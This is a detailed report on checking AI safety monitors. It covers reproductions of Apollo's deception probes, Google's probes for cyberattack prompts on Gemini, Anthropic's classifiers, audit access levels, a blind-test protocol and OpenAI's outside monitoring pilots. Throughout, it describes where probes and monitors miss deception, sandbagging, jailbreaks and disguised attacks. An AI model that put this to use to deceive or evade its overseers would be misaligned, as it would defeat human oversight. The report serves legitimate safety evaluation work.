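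Reproducing the AUROC also doesn't confirm the detection rate, because the AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) reimplemented the method and could reproduce Apollo's reported performance only by copying an apparent discrepancy between the released code and the method Apollo had described. Correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%, which means the probe would miss about 27 of every 100 deceptive replies instead of between one and five.

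The discrepancy is in how the released code sets the threshold. The probe's score for a reply is the average of its token scores, so the threshold should be a value that only 1% of harmless replies' average scores exceed. The code instead pools the tokens from all harmless replies and chooses a value that only 1% of the individual token scores exceed.

Suppose 95 harmless replies have 500 tokens each, all scoring 0.1, and five short replies of ten tokens each have average scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The short replies contribute only 50 of the 47,550 tokens, so a threshold just above 0.1 satisfies the rule for tokens. But it flags all five short replies, or 5% of all replies. Flagging only 1% of replies would require a threshold above 0.8, and the probe would then miss a deceptive reply that scored 0.7.

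Apollo's real data may not look like this, but the effect went in the same direction. Since the correction lowered the detection rate, it must have raised the threshold, so the original threshold flagged more than 1% of the harmless replies. Finding an error like this requires either the code or the scores of the harmless replies that Apollo used to set the threshold.

Code can also show details that written descriptions leave open. Two groups followed Apollo's approach but used different tokens. Cooney and colleagues trained their version of the probe on the last five tokens of the shortened statements, while Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, used every token except the last five of the full statement.

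### The transfer test on smaller models

The LessWrong post followed the recomputation with new probes, trained on five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Each model read the replies that Llama 3.3 70B had written for Apollo's three test sets. For every model, the post trained one probe on each set, then tested it on held-out examples from that set and on the other two sets.

The probes' mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from the dataset they were trained on. Their mean across the 30 cross-dataset tests was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing. Probes trained on roleplay and tested on sandbagging did worst.

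| Model | AUROC, roleplay probe on sandbagging | AUROC with the scores reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.157 | 0.843 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.186 | 0.814 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.205 | 0.795 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.221 | 0.779 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.273 | 0.727 |

A monitor using a probe with an AUROC of 0.157 would mostly flag the honest replies first. Chance can't explain results this consistent. Reversing the scores would make the probes fairly good at this task, but a company would need labelled examples of the new kind of deception to know to reverse them.

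These five results lower the overall mean, but the other 25 tests still average 0.52, which is close to guessing.

The probes may have learned something about the format of the datasets. The roleplays are free conversations, while the sandbagging replies answer multiple-choice questions. Probes trained and tested on sandbagging had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on every model, even the one with 1 billion parameters. Such a small model is unlikely to understand a much larger model's strategy almost perfectly, so the text probably contains an easier clue.

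Before looking at any transfer results, the author set a minimum AUROC of 0.94 for the roleplay probe on Llama 3.1 8B, to check that the method worked. The probe scored 0.9365, and the author disclosed the miss. Continuing was reasonable, because such a small shortfall couldn't explain a drop to 0.468.

The transfer test is good evidence that these small-model probes don't generalise, but it doesn't refute Apollo's result on the 70B model, as the author also points out. Three differences matter:

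- The small models weren't deceiving anyone. They were reading another model's deceptive replies, which may produce different activations from writing them.
- The author trained probes on Apollo's test sets. Apollo trained its probes on simpler data and tested them on those sets, so its published result was already a test on new kinds of data.
- Probes may work better on more capable models. Cooney and colleagues tested four kinds of lie detector, including an Apollo-style probe, on 31 open-weight models that had been told to lie. All four tended to do better on more capable models.

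### Retraining the probes on the 70B model

The most direct evidence about the original model comes from von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They retrained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with both of Apollo's kinds of training data, then tested whether the probes could recognise false statements from a model playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician.

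In the ordinary version of the test, true answers came after a prompt for a helpful assistant and false ones after a prompt for a character, so a probe could get a perfect score by recognising the prompt. Another version therefore used the same character prompt before both true and false answers.

They tested two other possible shortcuts. In one test, the model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The true answer appeared in round brackets, as "(13)", and the false one in square brackets, as "[11]", so only the false answer followed the instruction. In the other test, earlier examples in the conversation rewarded wrong answers, which made the false answer more likely than the true one.

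| Test | Instruction-pair probe | Roleplay probe | The researchers' own probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.862 | 0.941 | 0.980 |
| Same prompt | 0.438 | 0.819 | 0.976 |
| Only the false answer follows the instruction | 0.170 | 0.393 | 1.000 |
| The false answer is more likely | 0.399 | 0.720 | 1.000 |

The instruction-pair probe did worse than guessing when the prompt no longer revealed the correct label. Its score of 0.170 suggests that it classifies answers that break an instruction as dishonest, even if they are true. The roleplay probe did much better than the instruction-pair probe with a shared prompt, so the choice between Apollo's two training sets matters a lot.

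The researchers' own probe shows that better training data can help. They added questions with an instruction to answer falsely, so a true answer was unlikely and also went against the instruction. The two perfect scores at the bottom of the table are unsurprising, because this training targeted those shortcuts. The 0.976 is more impressive because the training data contained none of the characters.

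However, the model was told to play a flat-earther, while Apollo was looking for strategic deception, such as a model concealing insider trading. The results cast doubt on what the instruction-pair probe detects, but they don't show how often it would miss the kinds of deception in Apollo's own tests.

### Why different kinds of deception needed different probes

Natarajan and colleagues, who first published their paper in February 2026 under another title, asked whether better instructions would produce a better probe. They wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, including white lies, concealment, forged evidence and lying under pressure. They trained a probe on each pair using Gemma 2 9B and tested the probes on ten datasets.

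| Dataset | AUROC with Apollo's instructions | AUROC with the best targeted pair |
|---|---|---|
| Lies about known facts, under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Convincing a user of a claim | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Mean of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

No single probe came close to this improvement. The probe chosen for its average performance on separate validation examples reached a mean of 0.721, a gain of 0.032, compared with a gain of 0.108 from choosing the best probe for each dataset. Instructions about lying under pressure worked best for the first dataset in the table, and instructions about concealment worked particularly well for sandbagging.

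In one example that suggests why, the model was acting as a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answered a question about software problems in the 737 MAX. The probe with Apollo's instructions flagged the answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on outright lies didn't. The researchers suspect that the first probe responds when a model departs from what its role calls for, while the second responds more to whether the answer is correct.

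The gain of 0.108 is an optimistic estimate because the researchers picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results, and some of those probes may have scored best by chance. To check this, they repeatedly split each dataset in half and picked the best probe on one half. That probe was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% for a random choice among 16 probes.

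They also created a new test set for each kind of deception. The matching probe beat the one with Apollo's instructions in 12 of 16 cases, but it was among the three best probes in only eight. Random rankings would put it there in about three. Therefore, matching the probe to the deception helps, but someone who knows what kind of deception to expect still can't be sure of choosing the best probe.

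In a separate analysis of 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.5% for the choice of facts and 2.7% for the choice of layer. A similar analysis on Llama 3.3 70B gave 71.0% for the instructions. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive. The experiments by von Klinski and colleagues suggest a simpler possibility, that the probes partly detect whether an answer fits the instructions. Either way, a company should decide what kind of deception it wants to catch before it compares probes. If the bank is worried that an assistant will hide a failed payment, it should test a probe on concealed failures, not on false statements about geography.

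### A procedure for checking a claim

The checks on Apollo's probes suggest five steps, starting with the cheapest.

| Step | What the developer must release | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute the figures | Scores and labels for every example, including the harmless ones used to set the threshold | Errors in the arithmetic or the threshold stay hidden |
| Inspect the labels | Test texts with their prompts, and the rule for labelling them | Nobody can tell whether the "bad" cases are really bad |
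| Test simple shortcuts | Training and test texts | A probe that recognises a format can pass for one that recognises deception |
| Test on another dataset | Probe weights, layer, pooling rule and threshold, for a model with public weights | A checker has to train a substitute, and can't tell whether a failure comes from the original probe |
| Test on another model | Training data and code | A checker has to guess the recipe |

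A checker can recompute the figures with a spreadsheet or a few lines of code. They should reset the threshold using the harmless examples, scoring whole replies if the claim is about whole replies, and then count how many bad cases exceed it. Counting false alarms among the honest replies in the test scenarios is also useful, because these replies are closer to the cases that will cause trouble in use.

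Inspecting labels takes longer, but fifty examples of each kind are enough to reveal a common problem. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) told Gemma 3 models to lie and found that the models had answered correctly anyway in 29–41% of the supposedly deceptive examples. The probes detected these failed lies as well as the real ones, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 for both. The score therefore didn't reveal that these labels were wrong, and the probes were probably detecting the instruction to lie.

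Some labels depend on a definition that a buyer may not share. EleutherAI describes a reply in which the model says that Ankara is in Turkey, says it will now give a deceptive answer, and then says that Ankara is in Luxembourg. The benchmark Liars' Bench counts this as a lie because the model contradicts what it believes. A buyer may not want an alarm when the model has already told the user the truth.

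Training a model to lie may also change what it believes. Cooney and colleagues tested a model that other researchers had trained to believe its user was female and to deny knowing this. In new situations, it still assumed the user was male 23% of the time. If a model doesn't reliably hold the hidden belief, its denial may not be a lie, so a probe may be right not to flag it.

A search for shortcuts should start with a rule that doesn't use activations. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which Llama 3.3 70B falsely denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. Of the 139 lies, 125 were denials of knowledge, so a rule that flagged every such denial had an AUROC of 0.916. To remove this clue, the researchers compared only the 78 lies and 112 honest replies that used exactly the same sentence, "I do not know the answer."

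The text can still contain clues to the label when every reply is identical, because the questions differ. EleutherAI paired the same apology for not knowing with 60 questions that Gemma 3 27B could answer and 60 that it couldn't. Three language models that read only the text distinguished the two groups with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. They probably relied on how hard each question was for them, since different models tend to be able to answer the same questions. A checker should therefore also test how well the question alone predicts the label.

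Writing style is another shortcut to test for. Kumar had models answer in eight styles, including those of a pirate and a sarcastic speaker, and the probes on the 27-billion-parameter model fell to chance. When the training data included four of the styles, probes reached a mean AUROC of 0.983 on the other four. A probe that fails this test may therefore be worth retraining on better data.

For the test on another dataset, the checker should keep the probe and threshold unchanged and report each dataset separately, because an average can hide a dataset on which the probe's ranking reverses. Al Zami and colleagues report that a probe trained on instruction pairs had an AUROC of 0.12 on the hazardous questions with Llama 3.3 70B. EleutherAI tested five of its own probes after a lie-detection competition in July 2026, and each one reversed on at least one new dataset. A checker can start with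 the test collection EleutherAI released, which has 6,168 examples covering 28 kinds of data.

A probe's threshold can fail even when its scores still partly separate lies from honest replies. Cooney and colleagues found that, on models trained to lie, the Apollo-style probe had a median AUROC of 0.75 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.52, barely better than guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest replies that the probe classifies correctly. A company that gets a similar result could try setting a new threshold on its own data before rejecting the probe.

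Testing on another model means training a new probe. The old weights don't carry over, because the hundredth activation in one model has no particular connection with the hundredth in another. The LessWrong post reports results close to chance when the 70B probe was cut down to fit the smaller models. The new model should also write its own replies, so that the probe reads the activations of a model that is deceiving someone. If the new probe fails, the recipe may not suit that model, but the developer's claim can still be true of the original model.

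## Testing a monitor that outsiders cannot inspect

Everyone who checked Apollo's probes could download the model. Google DeepMind explained its method in detail in its January 2026 paper on probes for Gemini, but did not make the model available to download.

### Google's probes for cyberattack requests

Kramár and colleagues wanted to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with a cyberattack. This is hard because security staff and students ask similar questions for good reasons. A request to explain how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017, for example, is harmless.

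They trained most of their probes on about 3,200 prompts, nearly all of them short. They then tested the probes on prompts that differed from the training data in several ways:

- attack requests placed in large amounts of ordinary code
- conversations that begin innocently and become malicious over several turns
- attack requests combined with published jailbreaks
- attack requests that another Gemini model had rewritten to disguise their purpose

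Long prompts degraded the performance of earlier probe designs the most. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. At that length, averaging the scores across all tokens almost completely hides a short attack request.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
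| Linear probe, averaged | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| AlphaEvolve's probe | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 32.1% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The moving-average probe, which Anthropic had proposed, updates a running score after every token and keeps the highest value. It caught nearly all the long attacks but also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

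Google's rolling attention probe applies attention pooling to windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. A related design, MultiMax, has several sets of weights and selects the highest-scoring token for each. Google also tried about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, its system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its results. The two designs Google selected both resembled MultiMax.

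The new designs largely solved the problem of long prompts, but not the other problems. An ordinary attention probe could also handle long prompts if Google included them in its training data, but this made training 22 times as expensive. The rolling attention probe, which Google selected for further experiments, still missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks and over 40% of rewritten ones.

Google got its lowest error from a cascade that passed uncertain prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This did slightly better than having Flash read every prompt, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, and Google compared different thresholds on the test data. Engels, one of the paper's authors, has written that a language model is usually the better choice for classification. His exceptions include cases where low cost matters and cases where the model's own answers may not be trustworthy.

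### What the published numbers reveal

Readers can learn a lot without access to Gemini, because Google published nine error rates for each monitor. It also combined them into one "test error" and ranked the monitors by it: 2.04% for Flash, 2.64% for the rolling attention probe and 6.18% for the averaged linear probe.

The formula in the paper appears to weight each of the nine rates separately, which would give Flash about 3.1%. The published totals can be reproduced only by first averaging the rates within three groups, then weighting missed attacks by 5, false alarms on harmless security questions by 2, and false alarms on ordinary prompts by 50. Missed attacks therefore carry only 5/57 of the total weight. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have a test error of 8.8%, only slightly worse than the 8.63% scored by the moving-average probe, which caught most attacks of every kind.

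The heavy weight on ordinary prompts makes sense for a service with many harmless users. If one prompt in 1,000 were a short attack, the rolling attention probe would catch 91% of the attacks and flag about 0.7% of the harmless prompts, so only about 12% of its alarms would be for real attacks. But a company that cares more about missed attacks should look at the two rates separately.

Readers can also estimate some sample sizes from the published rates. The paper doesn't list the number of harmless multi-turn conversations, but all 16 false-positive rates for them are multiples of 1/61, so there were probably 61. The rolling attention probe's rate of 11.5% would then be 7 of 61, with a 95% interval from 5.7% to 22%. For long attacks, the paper lists 1,718 test examples, but nearly all the miss rates fit a total of 231. Google says it removed long attacks that matched its training data, which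 probably explains most of the difference.

The paper has two inconsistencies. According to its text, the best probe design beat all the language models, but in its results that design has a test error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of prompts that the best cascade passes to Flash is 8% in one place and about 3% in another. If all prompts cost about the same to check, using Flash alone would cost about 12 times as much as the cascade at 8% and 33 times as much at 3%.

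These problems do not suggest that the main result is wrong, but readers cannot find problems like them when a company publishes only one headline figure.

### What outsiders can retest

Google published the formulas for its probes, the training settings and an outline of the code for AlphaEvolve's best design. The paper comes with no probe weights or cyberattack prompts, and Google explicitly withheld the instructions for rewriting attacks.

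Other researchers have built their own versions from the formulas. *Speculative Probing* (2026) uses MultiMax as a baseline for four other tasks, including detecting when a model's written reasoning becomes repetitive. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses the rolling attention probe as one of its baselines for detecting harmful intent.

Google also ran a test that outsiders can repeat, using the open-weight model Gemma 2 9B and public datasets on subjects such as ethics, truthfulness and news. The attention probe and AlphaEvolve's designs had a median AUROC of 0.975, compared with 0.944 for logistic regression in an earlier study that shared two authors with this paper. But this test didn't include the shift from short to long prompts, so it doesn't check the main claim.

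It did reveal a possible weakness in the Gemini experiments. Google's linear probe reached only 0.814 on the same datasets, which Kramár and colleagues blame on training settings they had tuned for much larger probes. If they trained the linear probes for Gemini the same way, those probes may also have underperformed. Poor training probably doesn't explain why the averaged probe missed 99% of long attacks, because that probe missed only 14% of short ones, but poor training could exaggerate the other differences.

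Two October 2026 studies are further reasons not to assume that Google's ranking holds elsewhere:

- *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that attention pooling did consistently worse than averaging on two datasets of harmful and harmless answers. In one comparison, the difference was greatest for long answers.
- *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes on McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes data and tested them on a public collection of conversations with an AI assistant. The attention probe had an AUROC of 0.755, slightly below averaging, while McKenzie and colleagues' had reached about 0.96 on a 70-billion-parameter model. The study suggests that model size may explain the gap.

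An outsider could test Google's main claim more directly with an open-weight model that accepts long prompts, a public set of harmful and harmless security questions, and openly licensed code. They could train each probe design on the short questions alone, then insert questions not used in training into the code and compare how many attacks each probe missed. If the rolling attention probe again missed far fewer attacks than the ordinary attention probe, that would be good evidence for the method.

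Even a successful test wouldn't confirm that a probe on Gemini misses 3% of long attacks. Outsiders have to trust Google's labels, test prompts and measurements for that figure, and also its statement that the work informed the successful deployment of probes in Gemini. The paper doesn't report how closely the deployed probes match those it tested, and its error rates come from research datasets, not live traffic.

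### Anthropic's earlier probes

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes similar work at Anthropic to find a cheaper way to detect attempts to get instructions for biological weapons. Anthropic had been using separate language models as filters, and running Claude 3.5 Haiku as a filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 25% to the cost.

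| | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to detect | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons |
| Monitored model | Gemini 2.5 Flash | A model from the Claude 3 Sonnet family |
| Training prompts | About 3,200 | About 70,000, all synthetic |
| Form of the results | Nine error rates at a fixed threshold | Detection rates over a range of false-positive rates |
| Attacks aimed at the monitor itself | Tested, often successful | Not tested |

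Anthropic's moving-average probe did about as well as a separate model that used 2% as much compute as the monitored model. Retraining a copy of the monitored model's last layer did about as well as a separate model that used 25% as much. A cascade with either method as its first stage used less than a tenth of the compute needed to run the most compute-intensive classifier on everything, without a significant loss of performance.

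Outsiders can't check the exact savings because Anthropic published only illustrative cost figures. It withheld the true costs for commercial reasons, since they depend on confidential details of the model. About 2,500 of the harmful test prompts came from people who had tried to break Anthropic's safeguards, but those people had attacked different classifiers on a different model. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the probes might do worse against someone attacking them directly, and say this would need to be tested before deployment.

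Publishing a monitoring method is useful even if the model stays closed, because others can test the method on their own models. Because Anthropic had published the formula for its moving average, Google could test it on Gemini, where it raised too many false alarms. Google used a different model, training data and kind of misuse, so this isn't a failed replication of Anthropic's result.

Anthropic later combined probes with separate classifiers in a stronger system. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to the computing required, compared with 23.7% for the first version. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system refuses 0.05% of production traffic. It also reports that over 1,700 hours of red-teaming, or deliberate attempts to defeat the system, produced no attack that made the model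 answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

These results address two gaps in the earlier work, but both have limits. An attack that worked on seven of the eight questions wouldn't count as a success by this standard. The 0.05% figure comes from real traffic, so it is more relevant than a laboratory figure, but only Anthropic can see that traffic.

### What each level of access permits

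Outsiders could establish more about a monitor if its developer gave them some access to it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors of AI systems need more than black-box access, which only lets them send inputs and observe outputs. White-box access adds the weights and activations, and "outside-the-box" access adds information about how the developer built and tested the system, including its training data.

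An auditor who sees only a system's outputs can't study its filters separately. This objection to black-box audits also applies to monitors. If Gemini declines to answer a question about hacking, a user usually can't tell whether a probe blocked the answer or the model itself refused. Ordinary customers of a closed model therefore may not even see the monitor's alarms.

| Access | What an outsider can establish | What the outsider must still take on trust |
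|---|---|---|
| None | Whether the published figures are consistent, and whether the method works on an open-weight model | All results on the closed model |
| Alarms only | Detection and false-positive rates at the vendor's threshold, on any sessions the outsider can supply | Whether a different threshold would work better |
| Numeric scores | The AUROC, the rates at every threshold, and how much a change of wording affects the score | What in the activations causes a high score |
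| Probe weights and activations | The results of unlimited private tests, and how the probe compares with a simple one trained on the same activations | Whether the live service uses the same probe and threshold |
| Training data | Wrong labels, shortcuts and overlap with the test data | How well the finished monitor works |

A higher level of access doesn't always allow every test that a lower one does. For example, a customer who sees only a monitor's alarms can measure its detection rate, but an auditor who has all the training data and no alarms can't.

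*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives black-box testing more credit, arguing that an informative audit requires at least this much because it provides evidence about the actual system. The results also reflect how the system would behave in practice, and the auditor can use the same test on systems that work in completely different ways. Black-box access is less risky for the developer than stronger access. The paper does not settle when auditors need more than black-box access.

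Whether outsiders can check a monitor without inspecting it depends on the claim. They can check a detection rate of 93% with only the monitor's alarms and good test sessions. A customer comparing a probe with a monitor that reads text might prefer this kind of test, because it treats both the same way. But alarms don't show why a monitor fails, and no finite number of tests can rule out rare failures. A monitor that caught all 280 attacks in a test could still miss about 1% of similar attacks, and the test wouldn't measure how well it catches kinds of attack that the tester hadn't thought of. Casper and colleagues are right that auditors need to look inside for these purposes.

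Casper and colleagues also propose an intermediate arrangement in which auditors would write their own analysis code, try it on a mock model, and send it to the developer to run on the real one. The weights would never leave the developer's servers. An auditor could train a simple probe on the closed model this way and check whether the developer's monitor performs any better. However, some results could let an auditor reconstruct parts of the model, and Casper and colleagues describe designing a safe and flexible interface as an open problem.

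### A blind test of a vendor's monitor

A blind test requires only the monitor's alarms, so a vendor can agree to one without revealing how the monitor works. Suppose the bank wants to check a vendor's claim that its monitor catches 93% of malicious agent sessions and flags 5.5% of harmless ones. A third party, such as a security firm or a university group, would hold the test sessions and run the test.

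1. The bank and the vendor agree on a written definition of a malicious session, what counts as an alarm, and which stages of the monitor the test covers. They also agree on how to count technical failures. If the monitor crashes during an attack, for example, that should count as a miss.
2. The third party collects and labels sessions that the vendor has never seen. The harmless ones should include security work and other activity that looks suspicious, and should match the malicious ones in length and format.
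3. The vendor fixes the monitor and its threshold. If it needs to adjust the threshold to the bank's traffic, the third party gives it a separate set of harmless sessions. The vendor then deposits a cryptographic hash of the probe and settings, a short code that would change if anyone altered them.
4. The third party submits the sessions in random order, without labels, and records every alarm. The vendor agrees not to review the sessions by hand during the test.
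5. The third party publishes the number of sessions caught, missed and wrongly flagged, overall and for each kind of session. It also publishes any exclusions, disputed labels and earlier attempts at the test.

The last step prevents a vendor from taking several tests and publicising only the best one. The parties should agree before the test that the third party may publish the results even if they are bad.

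The third party can test an activation monitor by submitting finished prompts. But if the monitor is supposed to detect what the model itself does, replaying another model's sessions may produce different activations than the model's own actions would. In that case, the third party should prepare tasks, let the monitored model carry them out, and label the resulting sessions without seeing the alarms. It will need more tasks than malicious sessions, because the model will refuse some of them.

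The number of sessions depends on how precise the result should be. For an expected rate *p* and a margin of error *E*, with 95% confidence, the usual approximation is

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / E²

Estimating a detection rate of 93% to within three percentage points takes about 280 malicious sessions (3.84 × 0.93 × 0.07 / 0.03²).

| Rate to estimate | Margin of error | Sessions needed |
|---|---|---|
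| 93% detection | 3 points | About 280 malicious |
| 93% detection | 1 point | About 2,500 malicious |
| 5.5% false positives | 1 point | About 2,000 harmless |
| 0.05% false positives | 0.01 points | About 192,000 harmless |

If the vendor's claims are true for these sessions, the monitor should catch about 252 to 269 of 280 malicious sessions and flag about 90 to 130 of 2,000 harmless ones. Catching only 240 would be strong evidence against the 93% claim. The bank should decide beforehand what result it would accept, so it isn't tempted to explain away a poor one.

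The 280 sessions are enough to estimate one overall rate. If the bank wants equally precise figures for data theft and sabotage separately, it needs about 280 sessions of each. The attacks in each set must be different from one another, not variations on a few.

A large company can afford a test of this size. Labelling 2,280 sessions would take 380 hours at ten minutes each. Finding realistic attacks is harder than labelling them. If one real session in 1,000 is malicious, the third party would have to search about 280,000 sessions to find 280 attacks, so it will probably have to write most of them itself. The measured detection rate then applies to invented attacks, which may be easier or harder to detect than real ones.

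Most outside tests cannot verify a figure as low as Anthropic's 0.05%. The developer could let an auditor choose and review a random sample of its live traffic under a confidentiality agreement, although this requires far more trust than sending test prompts.

### Whether developers should withhold their detectors

Developers have a good reason not to publish a misuse monitor. Research has found that attackers can evade probes, and someone with a copy of the whole monitor could practise evading it without the developer noticing. Numeric scores also reveal more than alarms do, so a developer might reasonably show scores to an auditor but not to every customer.

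The strength of this argument depends on the model. Gemini's probe weights would be of limited use to an attacker or an outside researcher, because neither can obtain the activations to run them on. The risk is greater when a company sells a secret probe for an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, because an attacker who obtained the probe could run the complete system. But open-weight models are otherwise the easiest for outsiders to check, so keeping their probes secret also prevents the most outside checking.

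Trade secrets are a weaker reason. Anthropic's exact costs could reveal the design of its model, but a false-positive rate or the number of test cases reveals very little about it. Developers also have legitimate reasons to keep test data private. It may contain customers' conversations or questions about dangerous biology, and a public test becomes less useful once developers start training on it.

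These reasons justify withholding different things, so a developer can protect what is sensitive and still publish a good deal.

| Concern | What the developer can keep private | What it can still provide |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The deployed probe and its threshold | Scores and labels from a fixed test, without the texts |
| Trade secrets | The model's design and exact costs | Error rates, sample sizes and a description of the method |
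| Customers' privacy | Real conversations | Results on real traffic, alongside a test on invented conversations |
| Dangerous or reusable test questions | The questions themselves | A sealed test run by a third party |

The easiest improvement would be for developers to publish their test scores. Outsiders could then check the arithmetic, as they did with Apollo's scores. An auditor could confirm that the scores came from the monitor by picking 50 test cases at random and watching the developer rerun them. If the developer had falsified a tenth of the scores, the auditor would have a 99.5% chance of picking at least one false score.

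A sealed test gives stronger evidence because the developer can't prepare for it. It still requires trust in the third party that holds the test, which may depend on vendors for its income. Casper and colleagues point to financial auditing, where confidentiality agreements protect clients and legal rules limit conflicts of interest. The result applies only to the version tested, so the third party should keep some sessions unused for testing the next version.

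Developers who object even to a sealed test could train the same kind of probe on an open-weight model and release everything except dangerous test questions. This would let outsiders find shortcuts and labelling mistakes in the method without giving attackers the deployed probe, though it wouldn't replace a test of the live monitor. Google's Gemma experiment did part of this, but it used subjects such as ethics and news instead of cyberattacks.

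A vendor's refusal to release probe weights is not a bad sign in itself. Refusing to provide error rates with sample sizes, or to allow any independent test, is harder to justify. If a vendor refuses either, a company considering it should treat the detection rate as an unverified claim, or ask for supervised access at the developer's site.

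## Examining a developer's monitors from inside

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let two outside researchers work on its premises and test a monitor that its customers can't access. The industry calls this an embedded evaluation or assessment. Outsiders sign a contract that lets them read a monitor's code, study its records and question the people who built it, and that sets how much they can publish.

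Outside evaluators usually get less access. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol through an API in June. OpenAI gave it the final model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards) and the model's full written reasoning, and answered a questionnaire. METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR could use this access to study how the model behaves, but not to test the software that monitors OpenAI's own agents.

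### The METR and Redwood pilot

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, tested that software. It looks for misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against its developer's or user's intentions. According to a Reuters report published by CNA, the two researchers could read OpenAI's internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. They were accompanied on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

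A tester who can read a monitor's code can work out when the monitor is likely to fail and then test those cases. Without the code, a tester who can only submit sessions and count alarms has to find weaknesses by trial and error.

The researchers found gaps in the monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they published. OpenAI's statement leaves open whether it fixed any others. The researchers assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it during the exercise, so the results may not describe the current version.

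OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. METR and Redwood had agreed to this and given OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they couldn't independently tell readers about redactions. METR did say that OpenAI had redacted some findings, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story. The reviewers said they hadn't designed the pilot to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*.

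The pilot was more useful to OpenAI than to anyone else. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists three aims for outside assessments: to validate the company's safety claims, protect against blind spots and increase transparency. The pilot clearly served the second aim. It did less for the other two, because the public learned that two people could find new gaps in three weeks, but not how often the monitor catches misbehaviour or how many gaps probably remain.

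Reviewers could estimate the number of remaining gaps without describing any of them. Suppose two reviewers search separately. The first finds six gaps, the second finds five, and three are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's gaps, so those five are probably about half of all the gaps, which suggests a total of ten. Together they found eight, leaving about two. The estimate will usually be too low, because both reviewers tend to find the easy gaps, but readers would learn more from it than from being told that reviewers found "several".

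Anthropic's internal monitoring had gaps too. METR's list of publications includes a similar exercise there in March 2026, in which one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of the monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

The pilot provides little evidence about the monitors a customer depends on, because it covered OpenAI's internal agents rather than the activation classifiers that look for biological and cyber misuse in GPT-5.6. The news accounts don't mention activation probes. The bank therefore can't use the pilot as evidence that OpenAI would notice an assistant leaking account details, or that reading activations improves a monitor.

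### The four agreements of November 2026

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, a lab that studies AI systems. OpenAI described the agreements as a first phase, with longer engagements to follow. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI linked them to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

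The blog thezvi quotes the announcements by OpenAI and Apollo at length. The table combines them with press accounts of the other terms.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging training runs, and improving alignment |
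| Duration | Six people for four months | Not specified | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Not specified |
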